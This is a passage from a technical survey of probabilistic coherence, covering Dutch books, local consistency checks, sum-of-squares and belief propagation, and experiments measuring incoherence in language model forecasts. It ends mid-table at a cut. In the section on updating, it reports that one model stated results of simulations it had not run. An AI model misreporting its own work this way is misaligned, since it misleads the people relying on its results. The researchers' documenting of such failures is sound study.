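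Dragonevskiy also argues that a bettor can exploit overconfidence at the end of a chain, but this is true only in some cases. Adams's rule limits how improbable a conclusion can be, but a conclusion may be true for reasons unrelated to the argument, so a high probability for it can be coherent. But if the conclusion is the conjunction of the premises, it can't coherently be more probable than the least probable premise, and a bettor can exploit any excess.

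The usual measures of incoherence count absolute differences, so they can make serious conflicts about rare events look small. Suppose a reasoner gives "the dam fails" a probability of 0.001 and "the dam fails or is damaged" 0.0001. The first statement implies the second, so it can't be more probable, yet the guaranteed loss is only 0.00045 per unit staked. If a failure would cost a billion dollars, the first probability gives an expected cost of $1 million, but the second allows at most $100,000. The two probabilities also put the chance of failure, given that the dam fails or is damaged, at 10, although no probability can exceed 1.

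A small rate of loss is a large sum when the stakes are large. For the most coherent language model that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the average loss was about 0.002 per unit staked, or $2,000 on a total stake of $1 million. A bettor can also repeat the same bets until the reasoner changes the prices.

An adversary who chooses the questions makes all of this worse. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure of incoherence never falls when one adds sentences, so a new question can reveal a larger conflict but can't cancel one already found. Someone who happened to ask about river levels of 180 and 181 cm would find almost nothing wrong, so an adversary would ask about 150 and 200 cm instead.

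## Requiring consistency only among small groups of sentences

A reasoner who can't check all of their beliefs together can still check them in small groups. For groups of size k, every k basic statements must have a joint probability distribution, and groups that overlap must agree about the statements they share. The groups' distributions don't have to come from a single distribution over worlds. Computer scientists call this weaker standard local consistency.

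For any fixed k, the check takes polynomial time. With n basic statements, there are at most n^k groups, each with 2^k weights. Each group has k subgroups of size k − 1, and each truth assignment to a subgroup gives one agreement equation, so there are at most k · 2^(k−1) · n^k equations. A linear program can test whether some weights fit the stated probabilities, as long as each stated sentence mentions at most k basic statements.

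### Three statements that can't all differ

Suppose a reasoner gives A, B and C probability 1/2 each and is certain that any two of them have different truth values. The probabilities for each pair are consistent on their own, with 1/2 on "first true, second false" and 1/2 on the reverse, and each statement has probability 1/2 in both pairs that contain it. But there are only two truth values, so at least two of the three statements must have the same one, and no probability distribution over all three can match the probabilities for every pair.

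The conflict is large. A bettor can sell the reasoner a ticket on each of the three "these two differ" sentences for 1 apiece. At most two of the tickets can pay out, at 1 each, so the bettor gains at least 1 in total, or 1/3 per unit staked. The nearest coherent assignment lowers the probability of each of the three sentences from 1 to 2/3.

These beliefs can be written as weights on worlds only if some weights are negative. The six worlds where the statements don't all have the same truth value get 1/4 each, and the two where they do get −1/4 each. The total weight for any combination of truth values of just two statements is never negative. For example, "A and B are both true" gets 1/4 from the world where C is false and −1/4 from the world where C is true, for a total of 0.

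### Stronger checks and what they cost

The coherent probabilities form a solid whose corners are the worlds. The conditions on pairs define a larger solid around it, called the local polytope. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* describes the local polytope with O(n²) inequalities. The three-statement beliefs lie inside the local polytope but outside the solid of coherent probabilities.

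Sherali and Adams proposed a hierarchy of tighter solids in 1990. As *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019) explains, each level requires consistency within larger groups of sentences than the one before, and level n requires full coherence. Level 3 rules out the example, because no joint distribution on A, B and C can make every pair differ.

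The sum-of-squares method uses a different condition. Let each statement have the value +1 if true and −1 if false, so that the product of two statements averages −1 if they are certain to differ. In the version of degree ℓ, the reasoner gives an average to every polynomial of degree at most ℓ. The averages must add up correctly, the constant 1 must average 1, and the square of a polynomial of degree at most ℓ/2 must never have a negative average. Degree 2 is enough to catch the example:

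average of (A + B + C)² = 3 + 2 · (−1 − 1 − 1) = −3

| Check | Numbers needed for 100 basic statements | Catches the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Local polytope (all pairs) | 19,800 | No |
| Sherali–Adams, level 3 | 1.3 million | Yes |
| Sum-of-squares, degree 2 | 5,050 | Yes |
| Sum-of-squares, degree 4 | 4.1 million | Yes |
| Full coherence | about 10^30 | Yes |

Degree 2 can allow a negative probability for two statements both being true. Degree 2k rules out negative probabilities for every group of k statements. Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, show that for n statements, the computation at degree ℓ takes n^O(ℓ) time, and that degree 2n always finds a contradiction if there is one.

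Even low degrees can require a lot of memory. *Sum of Squares* (2014), a set of lecture notes by Barak, estimates that degree 6 with 100 variables would take about a petabyte. But low degrees detect many contradictions. According to *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018), they detect any contradiction that a simple kind of resolution proof can establish while keeping only a few clauses in memory.

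### Belief propagation

Belief propagation looks for locally consistent probabilities without solving a linear program. It starts from a model in which every statement and every linked pair has a factor that multiplies a world's weight. For each link from i to j, the program computes a message, which is a pair of numbers for "j is true" and "j is false":

message from i to j = Σ (factor of i) · (factor of the pair i, j) · (messages to i from its other neighbours)

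The sum runs over the two truth values of i. A statement's probability is proportional to its own factor times the product of all its incoming messages.

In the ferry example, a storm has probability 0.3, and a cancellation has probability 0.9 in a storm and 0.1 otherwise. The message from storm to cancellation is (0.34, 0.66), the probabilities that the ferry is and isn't cancelled. If the ferry is known to be cancelled, the message back is (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying this by (0.3, 0.7) gives (0.27, 0.07), and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives a storm probability of 0.79. When the links form a tree, passing messages once in each direction along every link gives the exact probability of every statement.

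When the links between sentences form a loop, belief propagation can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a world's weight is multiplied by 3 for each pair among A, B and C with the same truth value, and some evidence favours A by 2 to 1. The matching rule treats true and false alike, so the probability of A is 2/3. Belief propagation gives 0.71, because the evidence about A returns to it through B and C and is counted as new.

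If the three statements must all differ, each message is the previous one with its two numbers swapped. Messages that start with two equal numbers therefore stay the same, and the program returns the impossible beliefs from the example. From any other starting point, the messages keep swapping and never settle.

Despite this, belief propagation often works well. Decoders for error-correcting codes have long used it on networks full of loops. In 1999 Kevin Murphy, Yair Weiss and Michael Jordan found that it often converged on their test networks, and that when it did, its answers were close to the exact ones. But on a network for medical diagnosis, it oscillated and its output had no clear relation to the right probabilities.

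*A different type of pseudo* (2015), a blog post by Barak, reports that on random satisfiability problems, belief propagation correctly predicts the logarithm of the number of satisfying worlds only up to about 3.86 three-literal clauses per basic statement. It predicts that satisfying worlds exist up to a ratio of 4.667, but formulas with ratios above about 4.267 almost certainly have none.

Related methods can sometimes prove that their answer is optimal. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* searches for the single most probable world by splitting a network with loops into trees. If one world is the best for every tree, it is also the best for the whole network. When no world is the best for every tree, a program can tighten the relaxation by adding larger groups, as *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* (2012) does.

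### The beliefs of a bounded reasoner

Locally consistent probabilities can also represent the opinions of someone with limited time. Barak (2016), in *Computational Bayesianism, Sums of Squares, and Unicorns*, asks what it could mean to give a probability that 2^81712357 − 1 is prime. Whether the number is prime is already determined, so the uncertainty comes only from not having done the computation.

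Barak and Steurer call a set of averages that passes the degree-ℓ test a pseudo-distribution. They show that, under a mild condition, every system of equations has either a degree-ℓ proof that the equations contradict each other or a degree-ℓ pseudo-distribution that satisfies them, but not both. This resembles de Finetti's theorem, with a short proof in place of the Dutch book. A pseudo-distribution therefore describes a reasoner who has drawn every conclusion that has a degree-ℓ proof and no others. Barak and Steurer (2016), in *Proofs, beliefs, and algorithms through the lens of sum-of-squares*, point out that more computing time reduces the uncertainty even without new information.

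A standard example is a hidden group in a network. Suppose 10,000 people include a secret group of 91 who are all friends with each other, while any other two people are friends with probability 1/2. The network usually determines who is in the group, but finding them may be infeasible. A bounded reasoner can start by giving each person a 0.9% probability of being in the group. Most people have about 5,000 friends, so Bayes' rule raises this to about 3.5% for someone with 5,100. Two people who aren't friends can't both be members, so the reasoner gives that possibility probability 0.

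*Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016) also requires calibration. The estimates, averaged over networks that contain a hidden group, must equal the starting probabilities. But the reasoner may still have such beliefs about a group that doesn't exist. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016) proves that low-degree pseudo-distributions can describe a hidden group of nearly √n people in a purely random network of n people. The largest real group of mutual friends in such a network has only on the order of log n members.

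Unlike logical induction, this account gives definite running times. But its probabilities depend on the choice of proof system, and a reasoner who knows a method that sum-of-squares can't simulate should have different beliefs. Barak favours sum-of-squares because it matches the best known algorithms for many problems, but says that a fuller theory hasn't been discovered yet.

### How far local consistency can be from coherence

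If the links between statements form a tree, probabilities that are consistent across linked pairs are fully coherent. For a chain A–B–C, the distribution P(A, B) · P(B, C) / P(B) fits both pairs. More generally, consistency among groups of k statements is enough when the treewidth is at most k − 1. *The complexity of general-valued CSPs seen from the other side* (2017) gives the exact condition for optimisation problems, using a refined version of treewidth and a limit on how much the constraints overlap. The linear program also doesn't need to check every group. *Approximating Sparsest Cut in Graphs of Bounded Treewidth* (2010) describes a much smaller one based on the groups in the tree decomposition.

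The average error is bounded for networks of any shape. Prasad Raghavendra and Ning Tan published the main argument in 2012. If we learn the truth values of randomly chosen statements one at a time, each step reduces the uncertainty about a typical other statement by the average information that two statements still share. A true-or-false statement has at most one bit of uncertainty, so this average must fall to 1/T bits or less within T steps. We can then treat the remaining statements as independent, given those already learnt.

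The result is a real distribution over worlds that preserves the probability of each individual statement. If the original probabilities are consistent within groups of T + 1 statements, the probability of any sentence about a pair changes by at most about 0.59/√T, averaged over all pairs. An average error of 0.06 therefore takes groups of about 101 statements, far too many to check. The average can also be small while errors are large on the pairs the reasoner cares about, which may be only 30,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs that ten thousand statements form.

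The worst error has no comparable bound. Suppose we assign probability 1 to every pair among 100 statements differing in truth value. Any single pair can differ, but at most 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs differ in any one world. The nearest coherent assignment therefore has to lower at least one of these probabilities from 1 to about 0.505.

Much larger groups don't always help. Barak's *SOS Lecture 3* presents a theorem by Dima Grigoriev about parity equations, such as "an odd number of A, B and C are false". For any small ε, there are systems of these equations in n variables where no world satisfies more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the equations, but a pseudo-distribution whose degree is proportional to n gives every equation probability 1. These probabilities are therefore almost 1/2 away from any coherent assignment, while simply giving each equation probability 1/2 would have been coherent.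 The theorem needs no unproved assumption.

The proof uses a reasoner who can combine equations only if the result mentions at most s statements. From "an odd number of A, B and C are false" and "an even number of C, D and E are false", the reasoner can infer that an odd number of A, B, D and E are false. In a suitable random system, every derivation of a contradiction includes an equation with more than s statements, so the reasoner never finds the contradiction and gives probability 1/2 to whatever remains undecided.

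Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the same contradiction in polynomial time. But it fails if even a few equations are wrong. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some world satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where no world satisfies much more than half.

### Bettors limited to k sentences

Dragonevskiy proves that if bettors may combine at most k related sentences, their largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the largest distance from coherence in any group they can bet on. A reasoner who passes every k-sentence check is therefore safe from all of these bettors. The proof applies the equality between guaranteed loss and distance from coherence to each group separately. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that this equality, the local polytope and the NP-completeness of the full check were already known,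 and claims as new the correspondence between classes of bettors and levels of consistency.

The correspondence with Sherali–Adams is loose because Dragonevskiy counts stated sentences, while Sherali–Adams counts basic statements. For example, any five of the doctor's six beliefs about three genes are coherent, so a bettor limited to five sentences can't exploit them. But the six beliefs concern only three basic statements, so Sherali–Adams detects the incoherence at level 3. In a ring of 101 statements where neighbours must differ, a bettor needs all 101 "differ" sentences to make a sure profit, but level 3 is still enough to detect the incoherence. Sherali–Adams also includes joint probabilities that nobody has stated, such as the probability that two statements two places apart match.

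Dragonevskiy's claim that the check takes polynomial time for fixed k also assumes that the possible truth patterns in each group are easy to list. This assumption can fail even for a single long sentence, because checking whether the sentence is a contradiction means solving a satisfiability problem.

When sentences are short, checking small groups of them catches the most common mistakes. Checking pairs is enough to find a sentence and its negation whose probabilities sum to 1.19, or a dam failure that is more probable than "failure or damage". Checking groups of three is enough to find the mistake in the bridge and ferry example. Moving to the nearest locally consistent assignment reduces squared error in every world, just as repairing a single conflict does.

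How much protection this gives depends on who chooses the questions. If a decision depends on only k basic statements, their probabilities form a real joint distribution, so the calculation can't produce an impossible answer. But adding up results from many groups can produce one. Suppose a planner must pay 1,000 for every pair among A, B and C that has the same truth value. If the planner believes that each pair differs, the expected cost is 0. Yet at least two of the three statements must have the same truth value, so the planner will always pay at least 1,000.

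An adversary can look for such combinations. Suppose many informants each report one parity equation and the reasoner believes them all. If the equations are random and there are enough of them, the adversary knows without solving them that only about half can be true together, and can sell the reasoner a ticket on each for nearly 1. The reasoner could discover the conflict by Gaussian elimination, but only after recognising that the reports are parity equations.

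## Tests of coherence in language models

Researchers first tested the coherence of language models by asking for the probabilities of a few related sentences and checking one rule at a time, such as whether the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths did this for several families of models in 2024 and found systematic violations, as described in *Revealed Rationality*. Lukas Fluri and colleagues used similar checks to find mistakes on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) turned the checks into a measure of forecast consistency based on betting. They found substantial violations even in models that reason at length, and found that more consistent models forecast more accurately.

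Some tests from 2026 check everything that a set of answers implies, not just a few chosen rules, and some separate lasting contradictions from random variation.

### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns and collected 365,100 answers. They drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Each question went to a new session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

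A linear program then found the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to "from −1 to 0", 0.3833 to "from 0 to 1" and 0.8167 to "from −1 to 1". The first two sum to 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of them and sells a third of a ticket on the third gains 0.011 whatever happens.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of this profit.

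Accuracy varied much less than incoherence. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between probability and outcome, ran from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in incoherence but only 32 in Brier score. One reason is that daily returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who ignored the data and gave each range a probability of 1/4 would be perfectly coherent and score 0.214 every time, slightly better than the least accurate model.

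### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

Questions that link two stocks or several days raised incoherence. Adding joint events, such as "stock A falls below −1 and stock B rises above 1", increased the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. In the more closely linked sets, the joint events covered every way one of the single events could happen, so their probabilities had to sum to that event's probability. The guaranteed profit was 0.0010 higher in these sets for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days.

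Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, up to about a factor of ten. Andrews and Sarkar inserted short notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the seven notes raised incoherence significantly. The largest increases came from a note giving an uninformed guess of 70% and one expressing optimism about the stock.

They didn't establish why, but a slight pull towards the number in the note would be enough to cause this. If it moved every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the probabilities of an event and its complement would sum to 1.04 instead of 1, and those of the four ranges would sum to 1.18. Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Naming the company increased it a little, and adding a news headline increased it considerably.

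These experiments on linking and wording used only GPT-OSS-120B, which early trials had suggested was unusually coherent. Other models might react differently.

### Asking together and asking repeatedly

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared, and the rest was about the size of rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with few logical links increased it.

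Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and other future events. They tested three models on 30 groups of related questions. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures include every group that allowed a Dutch book, regardless of its size.

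A model that sees its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so coherence within a chat doesn't show that the model had those probabilities beforehand. Users who ask related questions in separate chats may still get incoherent probabilities. To avoid this by using a single chat, someone has to know in advance which questions are related.

Averaging repeated answers helps only if the answers vary. For GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so averaging brought only modest gains. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, reported larger gains with a forecasting system that searches the news before GPT-5.1 gives a probability. Averaging ten runs reduced violations by 42% for the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to 1, and by 53% for the rule that a sentence can't be more probable than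 one it implies. Both kinds of violation remained common enough that averaging alone would not make the forecasts coherent.

### Adding up over hidden causes

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a rule that takes more reasoning than comparing a sentence with its negation. The law of total probability requires

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

where z runs over the possible states of something hidden, such as whether a news source is careful. The test comes from a proposal for AI systems that average over explanations in this way, called Scientist AI.

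In one of Potash's examples, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives each source's record, how common careful sources are, and how often careful and careless sources are right. This information implies that one newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model must give each of these probabilities itself, in a separate call. The test compares its direct answer for the closure with a weighted average calculated from its other answers.

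Potash measured the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts each:

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Noise from wording | Lasting inconsistency | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
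| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The gaps were small on synthetic problems that stated every number, so that the task was a calculation. They were largest when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the target was a conjunction of several claims. On those problems, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, but 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

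The models did well on simple rules. For every model, the probabilities over the hidden states typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. In contrast, Zhu and Griffiths reported widespread failures on such rules in 2024, although the two tests used different questions.

Longer reasoning wasn't associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, but they differ from the others in many ways, and the settings for reasoning effort weren't identical. So Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

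### Noise from wording and lasting inconsistency

A gap can arise because a model's answers change with the wording of the question or because they conflict under every wording. To distinguish these causes, Potash put some problems in three wordings, including "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". If the gaps for one problem are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average zero, so the cause is sensitivity to wording. If all three are +0.3, the direct answer is consistently too high compared with the model's other answers.

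An average of three noisy gaps is rarely exactly zero, even for a model with no lasting inconsistency. If the noise has variance σ², the average of three still has variance σ²/3. The estimate therefore subtracts that amount:

lasting inconsistency² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − σ²/3

If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero. The estimate is a root mean square, so a few large gaps can push it above the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek.

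GLM and Gemini have the same average gap of 0.26, but most of GLM's gap comes from wording, so averaging over several wordings should reduce it. The part of Gemini's gap that persists across wordings is 0.28, and averaging would not remove it. A fixed correction wouldn't remove it either, because the direct answer is too high on some problems and too low on others.

The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 83 comparisons. Potash could establish a lasting inconsistency for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The estimate of 0.00 for Claude Opus 5.5 is compatible with any value up to 0.14, so it doesn't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

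### Does a gap reveal an error?

Potash's problems have exact answers, so the gaps can be compared with the models' errors. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). The average error was two to five times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

Part of this link is unavoidable. The direct answer and the weighted average both estimate the same probability, so the gap between them can't exceed the sum of their errors. If the gap is 1, at least one estimate must be off by 0.5 or more.

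Arithmetic also produces a correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error, because that error is one of the two that make up the gap. Even if the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the correlation would be between 0.4 and 0.5. Arithmetic could therefore explain much of what Potash measured. The gap is still a useful warning, since one can compute it without knowing the truth.

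But the gap between a model's direct answer and the weighted average doesn't show which one is wrong. When the gap was above 0.5, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. In one problem, DeepSeek correctly gave all the probabilities needed to work out what share of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. These imply a share of 0.605. Its direct answer was 0.6735, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That answer doesn't adjust for the fact that most of those batteries came from a better production line.

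A small gap between the two estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because both can be wrong in the same way. Even when the gap was at most 0.1, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average.

Coherence and accuracy also went together across the models in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but this may only mean that better models are better at both. Yuan and colleagues tested the link more directly by making the same forecasts coherent and scoring them again. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile them removed all the measured violations but made the score 4% worse. Averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%, though many violations remained. Most of the possible improvement in the accuracy of those forecasts therefore did not come from making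 them coherent.

Calibration is also separate from coherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error left the logical violations unchanged.

### High scores without knowledge

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released typed-decision models, mostly small models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers for tasks such as sorting support tickets. The benchmark applies 50 rules to each model, with 24 tests per rule. A model passes a test if its probabilities miss the rule by at most 0.05. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A reference program that always gives every answer the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance.

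The program passes many tests automatically. It gives 1/2 to any yes-or-no question and 1/2 to its negation, and its answers never change with the wording. But it isn't coherent. If a question has four options, it gives each 1/4. If two of them are merged, it gives each of the three remaining options 1/3, although the merged option should get 1/2. The benchmark's score is an average over rules, so it can be high even when a bettor could make a sure profit.

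The models did worst on rules about negation. When Feng negated a question with a fixed template, for example by asking whether "yes" would be a false answer to it, the probabilities for the question and its negation summed to within 0.05 of 1 in only 7% of tests. With more natural negations, they did so in 42%. In most of the failures with templates, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, which suggests that the models often ignored or misread the negation. The scores do not distinguish failures to understand a question from failures to reason about probability.

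### Stated probabilities and beliefs

A language model's probability for a sentence depends on how one measures it. One can ask the model to write a number, or read the probability it gives to "yes" as the first word of its reply. Li, He and Li (2026) compared these methods on Qwen3.8-27B in *Beyond Calibration*. For 480 statements of the form "the label is X", they measured how far the probabilities of each statement and its negation were from summing to 1. The average gap was 0.293 for first-word probabilities and 0.122 for written ones.

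The two methods also erred in opposite directions. With first-word probabilities, the sums were too low on average, and the model effectively answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. With written numbers, the sums were slightly too high. To profit from these errors, a bettor would have to buy tickets in the first case and sell them in the second. At least some of the incoherence therefore comes from the method of asking.

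Li and colleagues asked Jev, a commercial typed-decision model from TypeSafe, the same questions. Its average miss was 0.064, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain. When each item had three possible labels and the model judged them separately, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. Small conflicts between pairs of answers can thus grow when a program combines more answers. Part of the 0.064 may be sensitivity to wording, because two ways of saying that a label doesn't apply, "not X" and "either Y or Z", also gave answers 0.060 apart.

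Researchers can avoid relying on a model's written answers by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used this method on 12 older open models, with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The probe gave each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither, and did the same for conditionals such as "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the tested pairs were exactly coherent, but making them coherent typically required a change of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, depending on the subject.

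The 0.21% figure depends on a particular three-valued theory of conditionals, under which "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be true than P alone. Ordinary conditional probabilities are often higher than the unconditional ones. In the ferry example, a storm has probability 0.3, but 0.79 given a cancellation. The 0.21% figure therefore can't be compared with the guaranteed profits in the stock experiment.

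Dies and colleagues also measured how stable each belief was, meaning how often it stayed above the model's threshold for belief when combined with other statements that the model didn't reject. They then had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. Among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The probe was trained on labelled statements, so its output estimates what the activations represent and doesn't directly measure the model's beliefs.

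### Updating on new evidence

Coherence over time requires a reasoner's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after seeing new evidence. Suppose a model gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 and expects a test to be positive half the time. If it would move to 0.9 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one, the average is 0.6 rather than 0.5. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a bettor who knows these probabilities can be sure of winning from the reasoner with bets before and after the test. If the present probability and the average differ by D, the bettor can be sure of winning at most D/(1 + D) of the reasoner's starting wealth, or about 9% here.

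Their experiments used statistical models, not language models in particular. Incoherence often changed which data a program chose to collect next, but the harm from that change depended mainly on the model's accuracy. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found language models violating the same rule in controlled tests with simple random data.

Filbry and colleagues used two tasks to test how well models update their probabilities. In one, a model played Twenty Questions to identify an animal. In the other, it had to identify which of eight invented proteins a sample contained, using experiments whose probabilities the prompt specified. Five models without a reasoning mode switched on did badly on both tasks. Their final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that used Bayes' rule exactly.

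With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it improved greatly, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact program on the protein task. This is compatible with Potash's result about longer reasoning, because Potash compared different amounts of reasoning in models that all reasoned before answering, while Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with none.

In a harder version of the protein task, no simple formula gives the probabilities, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but reported results of simulations it hadn't run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers came close to the correct probabilities.

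*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play? (2026)* compares updates in the probabilities that models state with updates in probabilities read from their internal activations. In the early rounds, the internal updates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. Both followed it less closely as the interaction continued.

### Small sets of questions and newer models

None of these tests is large enough to make checking coherence computationally hard. The 14 basic questions in the stock experiment involve only four possible outcomes, and the largest set, about four days of returns, involves 256. A linear program can find coherent probabilities for such sets almost immediately, so NP-completeness doesn't explain the failures. The models fail because they answer one question at a time, misread some of the questions, or react to details that shouldn't matter.

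It also isn't known how the most coherent models would do on hundreds of closely linked sentences. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap of 1.5 percentage points comes from problems with only a few hidden states. Over a long chain of sentences, gaps of that size could add up, as they did for the river levels.

The tests don't cover the newest models either, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, after the experiments by Potash and by Andrews and Sarkar. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) includes both models, but it measures whether they answer easy questions correctly every time and doesn't collect probabilities. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, but it got only 92.4% of questions right on every repeat and close variant. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%. A model whose answers change between close variants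 of a question is likely to give incoherent probabilities too, but these percentages don't show how much a bettor could gain from them.

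## Training and building AI systems to be coherent

A developer can try to make a language model more coherent through training, which takes a lot of computation once but adds none to each answer. Correcting the answers afterwards takes extra computation for every batch of questions. The developer can also design the system around a single probability distribution, as a probabilistic logic program does, but the system then has to approximate that distribution for everything people might ask about.

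### A penalty for breaking rules

DeepProbLog trains a network on the right answers to questions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, showed how to train one on a logical rule as well. The network gives each basic statement a probability, and the penalty, called semantic loss, is

−log P(rule)

Here P(rule) is a weighted model count, the probability that the rule holds if the statements are independent.

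Suppose the rule is that exactly one of "the ferry sails" and "the ferry is cancelled" is true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the penalty is −log 0.74, or about 0.30. For larger rules, Xu and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit before training, then use the circuit to compute the penalty and its gradient. This works only if the circuit is small enough to be manageable.

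In one test, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid by deciding which links belonged to the path. Without semantic loss, the network classified 86% of the links correctly, but only 7% of its outputs were valid paths between the two points. With semantic loss, 70% were valid, and the share of entirely correct answers rose from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual links fell slightly, to 83%.

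Semantic loss can penalize coherent answers more than incoherent ones, so it doesn't measure incoherence. If the network gives both ferry statements a probability of 0.5, its answers are coherent, but under the independence assumption the rule holds with probability only 0.5, so the penalty is 0.69. The incoherent answers of 0.9 and 0.2 get a smaller penalty. To remove the penalty, the network has to give one statement probability 1 and the other 0, even if it has no information about whether the ferry will sail.

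### Teaching rules to a language model

A language model's probability for a word depends on all the words before it, so the independence assumption fails for whole passages of text. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) proposes an approximation for this case. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) avoids the problem by using only the model's probability of answering "yes" to questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?"

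They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on facts and rules about everyday things, and tested it on other facts. The table shows how often its yes-or-no answers satisfied each rule. The first column is an F1 score for factual accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Facts | A statement and its negation get opposite answers | If A implies B, "yes" to A brings "yes" to B | The same rule in reverse, from "not B" to "not A" |
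|---|---|---|---|---|
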